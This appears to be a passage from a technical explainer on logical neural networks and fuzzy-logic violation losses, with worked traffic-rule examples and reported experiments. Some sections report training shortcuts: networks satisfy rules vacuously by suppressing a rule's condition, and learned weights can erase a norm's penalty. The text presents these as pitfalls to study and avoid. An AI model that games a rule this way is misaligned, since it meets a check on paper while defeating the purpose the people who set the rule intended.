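| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

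A weight of 2 has the same effect as writing the condition twice, and a weight of 0 removes it. Doubling both weights lowers the result from 0.7 to 0.4, so weights measure absolute importance rather than shares of a fixed total. *Supplement to Chapter 6* (2023), which accompanies a book chapter on these networks, contrasts them with probabilistic soft logic, where a weight belongs to a whole rule. In a logical neural network, each input of each connective has its own weight, so the network can learn that one condition of a rule matters more than another.

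The bias sets how hard the connective is to satisfy. With two inputs of weight 1 and a bias of 2, the "and" formula becomes f(x + y), which is "or". A network that learns its biases without restriction can therefore turn one connective into another.

Learned weights are also a risk when the formula is a norm. With "red" at 0.9 and "not move" at 0.4, the red-light rule has truth degree 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. If training raises the weight of "not move" to 2.25, the sum becomes 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, so the rule is fully true even though the policy hasn't changed. Riegel and colleagues advise keeping the default weights on formulas added to penalise unwanted results, because training could otherwise remove the penalty.

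### Truth bounds and the four states

A detector output of 0.5 for "red" could mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none. Sulc and Naddour argue that a single number mixes up the strength of the evidence for a statement with the strength of the evidence against it. Logical neural networks separate the two by giving every neuron a pair of truth bounds [L, U], the least and greatest truth degrees that the evidence allows. Before a car has any data on the light, its bounds for "red" are [0, 1].

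To read the bounds as ordinary truth values, the designer chooses a threshold α above 0.5 and at most 1. The examples below use α = 0.8.

| State | Bounds | Example for "red" |
|---|---|---|
| True | Both at least α | [0.9, 1] |
| False | Both at most 1 − α | [0, 0.1] |
| Unknown | L at most 1 − α, U at least α | [0, 1] |
| Contradictory | L greater than U | [0.9, 0.3] |

The last case could arise if the camera supports "red" to at least 0.9 while a radio signal from the traffic light limits it to 0.3. Bounds such as [0.6, 0.9] fall between these states, and Riegel and colleagues interpret them as "more true than not".

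### Upward and downward inference

Inference alternates between two passes. The upward pass computes bounds for each formula from the bounds of its parts, and the downward pass computes bounds for the parts from those of the formula. Whenever a neuron receives new bounds, it keeps the higher of the two lower bounds and the lower of the two upper bounds.

Suppose the detector assigns "red" a truth degree of at least 0.8, the designer asserts the red-light rule with truth degree 1, and the policy hasn't chosen an action yet. All weights and biases are 1.

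1. The starting bounds are [0.8, 1] for "red", [0, 1] for "move" and [1, 1] for the rule.
2. In the upward pass, "not move" gets [0, 1] because "move" is unknown. From its parts alone, the rule would also get [0, 1], but the asserted bounds are tighter, so they remain.
3. In the downward pass, the rule is 1 and "red" is at least 0.8, so "not move" must be at least 0.8 + 1 − 1 = 0.8. "Move" can therefore be at most 0.2, and its bounds become [0, 0.2].
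4. Another round changes nothing, so inference stops.

The third step is a graded version of modus ponens, the classical rule that derives y from "x" and "x implies y". Other connectives work similarly. For instance, if "stop or reverse" is true and "reverse" is false, the downward pass raises "stop".

If the policy now assigns "move" a truth degree of 1, the lower bound of "move" rises to 1 while its upper bound stays at 0.2. The lower bound then exceeds the upper bound by 0.8, so the neuron is contradictory.

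The crossed bounds don't show which input is wrong. If inference continues, the same rule also applies backwards. The car is moving and the rule holds, so the light can't be red, and the upper bound of "red" falls to 0, below its lower bound of 0.8. One conflict has produced contradictions at two propositions. Riegel and colleagues suggest stopping inference at the first contradiction and adjusting the parameters from there, which limits the spread.

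Rules can also conflict with each other, whatever the policy does. If "ambulance behind" is at least 0.9 and the designer asserts the ambulance rule with truth degree 1, "move" must be at least 0.9. The red-light rule limits it to 0.2, which produces a contradiction of 0.7. A designer who checks the network before the policy acts learns that the rules need an exception.

Weights also change the downward pass. If the weight of "red" in the red-light rule rises from 1 to 2, its shortfall of 0.2 counts double, and the upper limit on "move" rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Flat stretches of a connective block inference. An "or" with truth degree 1 gives no upper bound for its parts, because many inputs produce a clipped value of 1.

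### The contradiction loss

Training minimises the task loss plus the contradictions at all neurons:

total loss = task loss + Σ max(0, L − U)

For the red-light rule, the contradiction loss at "move" often equals the violation loss. If "red" has lower bound r and the policy gives "move" the exact truth degree m, the rule limits "move" to at most 1 − r. The bounds then cross by max(0, r + m − 1), which is also the violation loss for r and m. The two losses differ when information is missing. If "red" is unknown, its lower bound is 0 and the contradiction loss is zero, so a car that hasn't checked the light receives no penalty for driving on.

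The contradiction loss also covers consequences that follow only from several formulas together, such as the conflict between the red-light and ambulance rules. Training can resolve that conflict in several ways, because Riegel and colleagues let it adjust the weights, the bounds on facts and the bounds on formulas. For example, lowering the asserted truth degree of the red-light rule from 1 to 0.3 would resolve it, because "move" could then rise to 0.9.

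This flexibility is useful for a database that contains mistakes, because a rule that repeatedly contradicts good evidence is probably wrong. Conflicting evidence shouldn't weaken an agent's norms, though, so the designer has to fix their bounds and weights and let training change only the policy.

### Keeping the connectives faithful to logic

With a threshold below 1, even the unweighted Łukasiewicz connectives can give the wrong logical result. At α = 0.8, two statements with truth degree 0.2 are both false, but their Łukasiewicz "or" is 0.4, which isn't false. Riegel and colleagues prevent such errors with linear constraints on the weights and bias. For an "or" neuron, these are:

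- αw − β + 1 ≥ α for every input, so that one true input makes the result true even if the others are 0
- (1 − α)Σw − β + 1 ≤ 1 − α, so that the result is false if all the inputs are false

Weights and biases also have to be at least 0. For an "or" with two inputs and α = 0.8, a bias of 1.4 and weights of 1.5 satisfy both constraints exactly. Inputs of 0.8 and 0 give 1 − 1.4 + 1.2 = 0.8, and inputs of 0.2 and 0.2 give 1 − 1.4 + 0.6 = 0.2. The constraints for "and" and "implies" follow from those for "or" by applying "not".

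The constraints require a special training procedure because ordinary gradient descent can violate them. They also prevent a weight from reaching 0, the natural way to remove an irrelevant condition. Extra variables can relax the constraint for a shrinking weight, but Riegel and colleagues say that these variables make the network harder to interpret and encourage overfitting, where the network fits chance patterns in its training data.

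Their alternative, the tailored activation, replaces the fixed function f with one that depends on the weights. For "or", let s be the weighted sum of the inputs. The function rises in straight lines between four points:

| Weighted sum s | Result | Value of s for two inputs of weight 1, α = 0.8 | Result there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1 − α)Σw | 1 − α | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| α × largest weight | α | 0.8 | 0.8 |
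| Σw | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Two inputs at 0.2 now give 0.2, and a single input at 0.8 gives 0.8, as the constraints required. When the weights change, the points move with them, so the designer can use ordinary gradient descent. If one weight falls far below the largest, its input may no longer make the result true on its own. Riegel and colleagues chose this so that a condition with a tiny weight has little influence.

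The tailored activation also removes the zero-gradient region. When two statements each have a truth value of 0.4, the tailored "and" gives about 0.13, with a slope of 1/6 in each input, so training can start to improve them.

Riegel and colleagues describe the resulting gradients as "large and reliable everywhere", but this doesn't hold for long formulas. With n equally weighted inputs, the threshold α has to exceed n/(n + 1), or the middle two points change order. Ten inputs therefore require α above about 0.91. At α = 0.92, the slope of the tailored "and" in each input is nonzero but below 0.01 wherever the result is false, and about 7 in the narrow band between false and true.

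The threshold α also determines whether training favours rules or facts. When α = 1 and the weights are equal, the tailored activation is the ordinary Łukasiewicz activation, whose flat regions protect the rules from change. Riegel and colleagues suggest this setting for regulated uses. A low α lets training revise the rules quickly, which suits machine-generated rules.

Downward inference also needs a correction, because a tailored "and" is exactly 0 only when all its inputs are 0. If one input is known to be true and the conjunction to be 0, inverting the function forces the true input to 0 and creates a false contradiction. Riegel and colleagues therefore compute a second set of bounds from classical logic and use whichever is looser.

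### Convergence

The first theorem in the 2020 paper is that the alternating passes of inference get within any chosen distance of their final bounds in finite time if "not", "or" and f are monotonic. A function is monotonic if raising an input either never lowers the result or never raises it. Lower bounds can only rise and can't exceed 1, and upper bounds can only fall and can't go below 0, so no bound can keep moving by more than a fixed amount forever.

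The theorem covers propositional logic, where the list of statements is finite. It doesn't extend to every rule about objects, because a rule such as "every number has a successor" can keep adding new objects and new bounds.

The passes may never reach the final bounds exactly. For example, an "or" neuron with a single input of weight 0.5 and a bias of 1 halves the truth degree of a statement. If the designer asserts that the statement implies its own halved version, each round halves the statement's upper bound, which starts at 1. The bound is below 0.001 after ten rounds but never reaches 0. Sulc and Naddour give a finite, exact result only for networks without cycles and with fixed parameters. They give no finite limit for networks with cycles.

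The converged bounds can also be looser than necessary. If "red" is unknown, the upward pass gives "red or not red" a lower bound of 0 + 0 = 0, although the law of excluded middle makes it fully true. This happens because the passes treat "red" and "not red" as if they could vary independently.

### Bounds on probability

Truth degrees are different from probabilities, but the second theorem concerns a variant whose bounds can be read as limits on the probability that an ordinary true-or-false statement holds. This variant uses different activations for the lower and upper bounds. For "and", the lower bound is the Łukasiewicz conjunction of the inputs' lower bounds, and the upper bound is the smallest of their upper bounds.

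If "red" has probability 0.9 and "no officer" has probability 0.8, the probability that both are true is between 0.7 and 0.8. It is 0.7 if the two statements are never false together, and 0.8 if "red" is true whenever "no officer" is. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.72, which is correct only if the statements are independent, and the theorem does not assume that they are.

Riegel and colleagues prove that if at least one probability distribution fits all the initial bounds, the computed bounds for every formula contain its probability under every such distribution. They do this by showing that no inference step excludes a distribution that fit the bounds before that step.

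An agent's policy can violate the theorem's requirement that the initial knowledge be consistent. If "red" has probability at least 0.8 and the red-light rule has probability 1, "move" can have probability at most 0.2. A policy that gives "move" probability 1 makes the initial knowledge inconsistent, so the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also doesn't cover a network with learned weights, because the variant's formulas contain no weights. The bounds can also be loose. When "red" is unknown, "red or not red" gets [0, 1], although its probability is 1.

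### Axioms for intermediate truth degrees

Complete proof systems for many-valued logics had usually dealt only with formulas that are fully true. A network with truth bounds must also handle formulas with truth degrees such as 0.5 or 0.8. *Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics* (Fagin, Riegel and Gray, 2020) provided axioms for reasoning about such formulas, and the journal version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (Fagin, Riegel and Gray, 2024).

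Fagin and colleagues found that separate statements about individual formulas aren't expressive enough. If "stop or reverse" has truth degree 0.5 in Łukasiewicz logic, the truth degrees of "stop" and "reverse" must add up to 0.5. Each therefore lies between 0 and 0.5, but these intervals also allow both to be 0.3, which would make the disjunction 0.6. They proved that no finite combination of statements about "stop" alone and "reverse" alone can express the constraint on the sum. Their system therefore uses statements about several formulas at once, each listing the permitted combinations of truth degrees. The pairs of bounds in a logical neural network can't store such combinations.

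The system has one axiom, that every truth degree lies between 0 and 1, and six inference rules. The key rule deletes every combination of truth degrees that is inconsistent with the connectives. The system is sound and complete for finite sets of statements, meaning that a statement is provable from such a set exactly when it follows from the set. Both properties also hold for formulas with weights.

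Fagin and colleagues also give a procedure for Łukasiewicz and Gödel logic that decides whether some statements imply another. It searches for truth degrees that make the conclusion fail while satisfying all the other conditions. Each clipped connective splits the search into cases, and within each case the conditions are linear, so linear programming can solve them. The number of cases can double with every formula, reaching about a million for 20 formulas. The general problem is at least as hard as the well-known hard problems of classical logic.

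The paper concludes that these results provide sound and complete inference for logical neural networks. That holds for the axioms and the linear programming procedure, but not for the faster upward and downward passes, which can't establish "red or not red". A designer who gets wide bounds from the passes therefore can't tell whether the rules leave the question open.

*New Foundations of Reasoning via Real-Valued First-Order Logics* (Badia, Fagin and Noguera, 2025) extends the approach to logics with the quantifiers "for every" and "there is".

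### The 2020 experiments

Riegel and colleagues reported three sets of experiments, which they called preliminary. None involved an agent that chooses actions.

The first experiment reused part of the smokers-and-friends data from *Logic Tensor Networks*, with eight people and five general rules. A second run added three rules that another program had learned from the data. The eight rules together produced 121 contradictions, 117 from two of the added rules. Training removed every contradiction in 100 rounds by loosening facts and rules. With five rules, "friends of smokers smoke" ended with bounds of 0.65 to 1, whereas the logic tensor network had given it a single satisfaction score of 0.96. With eight rules, "smokers get cancer" ended with bounds of 0.5 to 1, which give almost no information about whether the rule holds.

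The team also tried restoring the missing gradients by ignoring the clipping when computing them, while still clipping the values. This removed contradictions slightly faster than the ordinary Łukasiewicz version but loosened the facts and rules more. The ordinary version stayed closer to the original facts and drew more useful conclusions. For these formulas, the zero-gradient region hindered training less than it did in the experiments with digit images.

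The second set tested deduction on the Lehigh University Benchmark (LUBM), an artificial database about a university. The network had 257 nodes and 102,707 facts, and its bounds settled after three or four rounds of inference. It then answered all 14 benchmark queries correctly and completely. Among three established reasoning programs, Stardog did equally well, Blazegraph found 78 percent of the answers on average, and Virtuoso found 72 percent.

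The researchers then added a false rule, that people receive degrees from persons instead of universities, and a correct rule, that no university is a person. The contradictions appeared at the false rule, the network reduced that rule's weight, and all 14 answers were correct again. The researchers tested only this single, simple error and left harder ones to future work.

The third set used TPTP, a library of more than 22,000 problems for theorem provers. The team took 937 problems about common-sense reasoning but dropped those that used functions or equality, which the network couldn't handle. Only 25 remained, all at the lowest difficulty level, and the network proved each within seconds. This shows that the passes can carry out classical proofs, but it is weak evidence that they can handle difficult ones.

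### Later work, scaling and software

Sulc and Naddour's modal network is the most direct continuation of logical neural networks. It reuses the truth bounds, the two passes and the contradiction loss, and adds neurons for necessity and possibility. Its software, torchmodal, is a separate package built on PyTorch, a library for training neural networks.

Other recent papers mostly use IBM's design as a point of comparison. *Predicate Neuron* (2026) lists it among networks that include logical rules as soft constraints. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) criticises its continuous weights, because a neuron with arbitrary weights only approximates a logical connective. The paper's own networks use a step called crystallization, which guarantees that each neuron is an exact Łukasiewicz connective and allows the weights to be read directly as a formula. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic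 AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (2025) left IBM's network out of its benchmark, which tested whether neurons can learn the right connective from data. In IBM's network, the designer supplies the formula.

Rules that relate many objects remain hard to scale. A rule that relates four people, as two rules in the smokers experiment do, has 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 combinations for eight people and 100 million for a hundred. Riegel and colleagues warn that passing every object to every neuron wastes computation, and they suggest working backwards from the query to find the combinations that matter. The problem affects traffic rules about who goes first at a crowded junction, but not rules that mention only one car and one light.

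IBM still offers its software for installation from GitHub. According to RepositoryStats' *IBM / LNN* page, the project began there in November 2021 and had 109 recorded changes about three years later. The latest change was then about a year old, so it was made in late 2023 or 2024. A team that wants to use the original software for an agent will probably have to maintain it themselves.

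## Training with a violation loss

A designer can train on rules without building a logical neural network. Any network that learns by gradient descent can take a violation loss as an extra term. Each training step then has five parts:

1. The network processes a batch of situations and gives each predicate a truth degree.
2. The software evaluates every rule in every situation.
3. It combines the results into a single violation loss.
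4. It multiplies that loss by the penalty weight and adds the task loss.
5. It computes the gradient of the total and moves the parameters a small step against it.

*Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2023) gives a small example from a driving video. A network has drawn three boxes around possible road users and scored each box for three labels. The rules are "if it is moving, it is a car" and "it is not both moving and stopped". The table below uses the Łukasiewicz connectives instead of the Gödel ones in the original example.

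| Box | Car | Moving | Stopped | "Moving implies car" | "Not both moving and stopped" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Stoian and colleagues average the truth degrees over all boxes and rules. The six truth degrees here average 0.67, so the violation loss is 0.33. Both rules fail in box 3, so "moving" gets a slope from each, and its total slope is twice that of "stopped". If the box contains a moving car, lowering "moving" is the wrong correction, and only the task loss, which uses the human labels, can counteract it.

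The fifth part normally uses ordinary arithmetic. Leuştean and Macovei use Łukasiewicz operations for this part too, combining the learning rate with the size of each slope through the Łukasiewicz "and". For example, a learning rate of 0.6 and a slope of 0.5 give a step of 0.1. A typical learning rate of 0.01 would give no step unless the slope exceeded 0.99.

### Mean or minimum

The third part allows several choices. In the example, taking the mean gives a violation loss of 0.33. Taking the minimum truth degree, 0.2, gives a loss of 0.8. The strict Łukasiewicz conjunction adds up all the violations, which total 2.0, so its truth degree is 0 and its gradient is zero.

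The mean gives a gradient to every violated rule, but it also makes each rule's influence depend on the number of rules. Stoian and colleagues use a penalty weight of 10 and average over 243 rules, so each rule has an effective weight of about 0.04. In the red-light example, the car stops only if the weight of its rule exceeds 1, so if that rule were one of 243 in an average, the penalty weight would have to exceed 243. Summing the violations instead of averaging them avoids this problem.

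Averaging over situations does less harm, because the task loss usually averages over the same situations and shrinks by the same factor. Rules that rarely apply are still a problem. If a rule applies in one situation out of a thousand, only about 6 percent of batches of 64 situations include one where it does.

With the minimum, only the worst case contributes to the gradient until that case improves, which makes training sensitive to errors. If the detector mistakes one green light for red, that moment may supply the rule's whole gradient. The minimum also changes the balance between the violation loss and the task loss. In a batch of 64, the worst situation has full weight in the violation loss but a weight of only 1/64 in the task loss.

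A compromise between the mean and the maximum is to square the violation losses, average them and take the square root. For a drive of a hundred moments with one complete violation and no others, the mean loss is 0.01, the root mean square is 0.1 and the maximum is 1. Using a higher power and its matching root brings the result closer to the maximum.

### Choosing the penalty weight

To find good penalty weights, Flinkow and colleagues (2023) trained with fifteen values between 0 and 10 for each combination of dataset, rule and logic. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the best weight for the same rule ranged from 0.4 to 10 depending on the logic. Compliance did not rise steadily with the weight, and results from short training runs did not predict those from long ones. With a badly chosen weight, a good logic could perform worse than a poor one.

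The Łukasiewicz implication needed large weights. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, a weight of 4 raised compliance from 84.3 to 97.3 percent but lowered accuracy from 77.6 to 64.6 percent. On CIFAR-10, a weight of 6 raised compliance from 48.7 to 87.8 percent and lowered accuracy by only three points. The team concluded that searching for a suitable weight is too resource-intensive for real applications.

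Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan's next study, *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (2024), used GradNorm to adjust the weights during training so that the task loss and the violation loss improve at similar rates. This removes the need to search for weights and makes comparisons between logics fairer. For a norm, however, the designer wants violations below some limit with the least loss of task performance, rather than equal rates of improvement.

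Constrained optimisation expresses that goal directly. The designer chooses a limit ε for the violation loss, and the software adjusts the weight λ after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (violation loss − ε))

The weight is then called a dual variable. It rises while the violation loss exceeds the limit and falls while the loss is below it, and η sets how fast the weight changes.

With this method, the average violation over all rounds can meet the limit even though the policy from a single round may not. In the red-light example, "red" is 0.9, the task loss is 1 − move, and ε is 0.05, so the best permitted value of "move" is 0.15. Suppose that the policy fully minimises the total loss after every change of weight. It then chooses "move" = 1 whenever λ is below 1 and "move" = 0.1 whenever λ is above 1. The weight rises by 0.85η in the first case and falls by 0.05η in the second,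 so it stays near 1, and the car drives through the light in about one round out of 18.

The augmented Lagrangian method stops the oscillation in this example by adding a squared term, (ρ/2) × (violation loss − ε)². With ρ and η both set to 2 and a starting weight of 0, the first minimum is at "move" = 0.65. The weight then rises to 1, and the next minimum is at 0.15, as intended. For deep networks, the method is not generally guaranteed to find the best permitted policy. The limit also applies only to the average over the training situations, so a policy can meet it despite a few serious violations if most moments are harmless.

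### When the loss is convex

Guarantees of this kind usually require a convex loss. A loss is convex if its value halfway between any two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. Gradient descent on a convex loss can't get trapped in a suboptimal local minimum. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) notes that machine learning researchers widely regard convexity as desirable.

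Many Łukasiewicz losses are convex in the truth degrees. "Red implies not move" is the same as "not red, or not move", and its loss is max(0, red + move − 1). Any list of statements joined by "or", with or without negations, has a loss of this kind, called a hinge loss, which is the larger of zero and a linear function. Hinge losses are convex, and so are their sums with positive weights. The product loss, red × move, is not convex, because it is 0 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 0.25 halfway between them.

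Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2017) built hinge-loss Markov random fields, the probability models behind probabilistic soft logic, on this property. Each rule contributes a weighted hinge loss, and finding the most probable truth degrees is a convex problem that computers can solve for very large sets of rules. Giannini, Diligenti and colleagues (2018) described a larger convex fragment of Łukasiewicz logic. It contains the formulas built from predicates and their negations with the Łukasiewicz "or" and the weak "and", which takes the minimum.

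Other formulas can have non-convex losses. Gradient descent on one such formula, "(a and b) or (c and not a)", got stuck from about one in six starting points. Rewriting a formula sometimes makes its loss convex. For example, the non-convex rule "if a or b, then c" can be split into "if a, then c" and "if b, then c", which together have a convex loss.

Convexity also has a drawback when a rule requires exactly one of two actions. For example, the rule "stop or reverse, but not both" can be written as "stop or reverse" and "not stop, or not reverse". The two Łukasiewicz losses add up to |stop + reverse − 1|, which is zero for either permitted choice but also when both truth degrees are 0.5. An agent that treats those degrees as independent probabilities breaks the rule half the time. Any nonnegative convex loss that is zero for both permitted choices has this problem, because it must also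 be zero halfway between them.

In a deep network, gradient descent changes parameters instead of truth degrees, and the loss is no longer convex in those parameters. Suppose a network has two parameters and computes move = w₁ × w₂, with "red" at 0.9. The violation loss is zero at (2, 0) and (0, 2), but at their midpoint, (1, 1), "move" is 1 and the loss is 0.9. The loss stays convex only if each truth degree is a linear function of the parameters, as in some simple models with fixed input features.

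### Warm-up

Without convexity, the result of training depends on the network's starting weights. A new network's outputs are nearly random, and the quickest way to satisfy an implication may be to lower the truth value of its condition on every input. Designers therefore often use a warm-up, training the network on the task alone before adding the violation loss.

Stoian and colleagues tested this on driving videos from ROAD-R, using human labels for 10 percent of the training data and adding the same amount of unlabelled video. Without any rules, the network's detection score was 24.49 out of 100.

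| Logic | Rules on labelled data only | Unlabelled data added, no warm-up | Unlabelled data added, with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 26.24 | 25.48 | 26.75 |
| Product | 24.53 | 25.79 | 27.24 |
| Gödel | 26.34 | 26.38 | 26.76 |

The warm-up helped all three logics, although the gains are small and each score comes from the best point of a run on the validation data. An agent that learns by acting isn't learning the rule during the warm-up, so it should spend that phase in a simulator.

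### Searching for the worst case

A violation loss has no effect on the network unless training includes situations where the network breaks the rule. In 2023, Flinkow and colleagues evaluated rules only on the training data, and they later found that this had limited the rules' effect. Their 2024 study searched for violations outside the data, using a method from DL2, a system Fischer and colleagues published in 2019.

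DL2 gives a true statement a penalty of 0 and a false one a positive penalty. The penalty for "x is at most y" is max(x − y, 0). DL2 adds penalties for "and" and multiplies them for "or". Łukasiewicz conjunction also adds violation losses, but caps the sum at 1. The "or" matches product logic. DL2 has no general "not", so the software has to rewrite "not (x is at most y)" as "y is less than x".

DL2 penalties depend on the units because they are differences between raw numbers. Exceeding a limit of 20 by 1 gives a penalty of 1, and exceeding a limit of 20,000 by 1,000 gives a penalty of 1,000. The fuzzy comparison divides the difference by the sum of the two numbers, so the violation loss is about 0.024 in both cases.

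For a rule that must hold for every input in some region, the software searches for the worst input before each update:

1. It picks a random input in the region.
2. It computes the gradient of the violation loss with respect to the input, keeping the parameters fixed.
3. It moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and brings it back if it has left the region.
4. After a set number of repetitions, it uses the input it has reached to update the parameters.

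This procedure is called projected gradient descent. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023) object in *Logic of Differentiable Logics* that, by using it, DL2 handles "for every" outside its logic. They designed a language in which "for every" is part of the formula.

Random tests and worst-case tests can give very different results. In the 2024 study, one rule for handwritten digits required that small changes to the pixels change no output by more than 0.1. A network trained without the rule satisfied it on 79.4 percent of randomly altered images but on only 0.02 percent of images altered by the worst-case search. Training with the fuzzy loss raised the worst-case rate to 93.5 percent, and training with DL2 raised it to 80.8 percent. Accuracy fell from 99.2 percent to 91.0 percent with the fuzzy loss and 93.0 percent with DL2.

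The search can fail because the loss is flat at zero wherever the network already satisfies the rule, so a search that starts there has no gradient to follow. Random restarts help, but a failed search still looks the same as a search on a network that always satisfies the rule. When the team ran a formal verifier on similar networks, it confirmed the rule for far fewer images than the search results had suggested.

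*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) extended the search from small changes around known inputs to rules of the form "if the input satisfies P, the output satisfies Q". P sets a lower and an upper bound for each input variable, and the search looks for the worst point in the resulting box. The bounds must be constants, so the framework can't directly express a condition such as "the drone is above the diagonal line", where the limit on height depends on horizontal position.

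This design helps with norms because the network may appear in Q but not in the condition P, so training can't satisfy the rule by making P false. For example, if a simulator supplies the colour of the light, training can only change what the car does at a red light.

The framework's main test used a controller for a simulated gliding drone that should follow a straight line. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which the search found no violation. The "fuzzy" column for the second rule shows the Łukasiewicz result.

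| Rule | No rule loss | DL2 | Fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: pitch down | 34.4 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Near the line at a suitable angle: steer moderately | 0 | 95.3 | 82.8 |
| Just above the line, fast and pitching down: pitch up | 0 | 95.3 | 92.2 |
| Near the line: react smoothly to small input changes | 0 | 71.9 | 93.8 |

Compliance cost precision. For the second rule, the typical steering error rose from 3 percent of the output range to about 9 percent.

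The Gödel and product logics also scored 82.8 on the second rule. That rule puts a lower and an upper limit on one output, which can't break both at once. One of the two comparisons therefore always has truth degree 1, so every t-norm returns the truth degree of the other. The Yager logic scored 85.9, although the same argument applies to it. Every percentage in the drone results is a multiple of 1/64, so this difference is probably two test cases.

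### How the logics compare

The 2024 study trained image classifiers for 50 passes through the data, using the worst-case search and GradNorm for every logic. One experiment compared the logics' versions of "and" and "or" on German traffic signs. The rule required each group of related signs, such as speed limits, to have a total probability near 0 or near 1. Without the rule, 63.6 percent of the test images complied at the worst point the search could find. Training with the rule raised this to 88.6 percent with DL2, 92.8 with product logic, 93.1 with Yager, 93.6 with Gödel and 94.2 with Łukasiewicz. Accuracy stayed between 98.0 and 98.7 percent.

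Product logic is the only t-norm logic in the study with shadow-lifting, but this property didn't matter much here. The Łukasiewicz "and" did well despite its zero-gradient region. The rule joins only six groups, and the network satisfied most of it before being trained on the rule.

Two other experiments compared implications. On handwritten digits, the rule concerned the total probabilities of the even and odd digits. On CIFAR-10, rules such as "if cat has at least 0.1, dog has at least as much as frog" described which classes resemble each other. Compliance is again measured at the worst point the search found.

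| Implication | Digits: accuracy | Digits: compliance | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule loss | 91.4 | 25.2 | 62.8 | 37.0 |
| DL2 | 91.5 | 72.4 | 65.5 | 61.7 |
| Łukasiewicz | 90.8 | 99.9 | 18.7 | 97.1 |
| Product, "not a, or b" | 91.1 | 99.9 | 13.1 | 13.3 |
| The same, reshaped by an S-curve | 91.0 | 99.7 | 16.1 | 9.5 |
| Product, residuum | 91.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 79.7 |
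| Gödel, "not a, or b" | 90.4 | 77.6 | 13.9 | 21.8 |
| Gödel, residuum | 91.7 | 89.5 | 58.9 | 86.1 |
| Yager | 90.7 | 99.6 | 16.6 | 24.6 |

With the Łukasiewicz implication, the photograph classifier satisfied the rules almost perfectly but recognised almost nothing. For comparison, guessing among ten classes would be right 10 percent of the time. Flinkow and colleagues explain that the network learned to give "cat" a low score even for pictures of cats, which makes the rule vacuously true because its condition is false. They write that the Łukasiewicz implication can't lower the condition's truth value, but their list of derivatives gives a slope of −1 with respect to the condition, which is consistent with this result.

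In the digit experiment, the network learned a similar shortcut while keeping good accuracy. The rule has one half for even digits and one for odd digits. With the Łukasiewicz implication, the condition of one half was true and that of the other was false for every image, whichever digit it showed. A network can do this and still recognise a 3. If it gives 0.24 to "3" and 0.152 to each of the five even digits, "3" is the most likely digit even though the even digits together hold 76 percent of the probability.

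With the Gödel residuum, which never changes the condition, the classifier kept most of its accuracy on the photographs and reached 86.1 percent compliance. The same implication performed worst in van Krieken and colleagues' 2020 experiments, where the network had to revise its conditions to learn from unlabelled images. This reversal supports leaving the condition unchanged when the rule is a norm, although none of these classifiers chose actions.

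Flinkow and colleagues conclude that strong gradients matter more than logical properties and that no logic is best for every task. The whole study took about 59 hours on one GPU.

### Memory and time

Memory use depends on the number of situations, rules and labels. A video detector may check 55,000 candidate boxes per frame. The standard implementation stores an array with one number for every combination of box, rule and label, so the array for ten frames, 200 rules and 50 labels takes about 20 gigabytes. Computing the loss and its gradient requires five such arrays, or about 100 gigabytes.

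Stoian and colleagues avoid these arrays because most rules mention only a few labels. Their method keeps one number for each pair of box and rule, starting at 0, and goes through the labels one at a time. For the Łukasiewicz "or", it adds the label's score to every rule that contains the label, or 1 minus the score if the rule negates it, and caps the sum at 1. For box 1 and "not moving, or car", it adds 0.1 for "car", then 0.3 for "not moving", which gives the 0.4 in the first table. This works because the order and grouping of the terms don't affect the result. On a 24-gigabyte graphics card, the standard method could handle at most 40 rules, and the new one handled all 243.

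The Łukasiewicz loss improved detection at every amount of labelled data in that study, by 1.75 points with 10 percent of the labels, 2.51 with half and 1.03 with all of them. The Gödel loss gained up to 3.95 points with 20 percent of the labels but lost 1.23 with the full set. The product loss never changed the score by more than half a point.

Training time remains a problem. In *ROAD-Waymo*, Khan, Teeti and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on about 198,000 frames of American traffic with 251 rules in the loss. This made training about 2.75 times slower but did not slow the finished network. On the test data, the Łukasiewicz loss improved the scores for road users, actions and locations by 0.28, 0.13 and 0.12 points. The Gödel loss raised the location score by 1.17 points but lowered the action score by 0.34. The comparison does not show how much the ordinary detector would have improved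 with 2.75 times as much training.

Searching for worst cases adds computation because each search step requires another pass through the network. The 2025 digit experiment used 20 steps and 30 restarts, or up to 600 extra passes per update.

### Logic losses for language models

LoCo-LMs, by Calanzone and colleagues, is one of two recent logic losses for language models that use probabilities instead of Łukasiewicz operators. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), it trains a model to maximise the probability that its beliefs satisfy given constraints. For the red-light rule, with "red" at 0.9 and "move" at 0.6, that probability would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46 if the two statements were independent, whereas the Łukasiewicz truth degree is 0.5.

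Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, train a small network to judge a language model's answers without human labels. It reads the model's internal activations and gives a probability p that an answer is right and a probability q that it is wrong. Exactly one of the two should hold, and the loss for this rule is:

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

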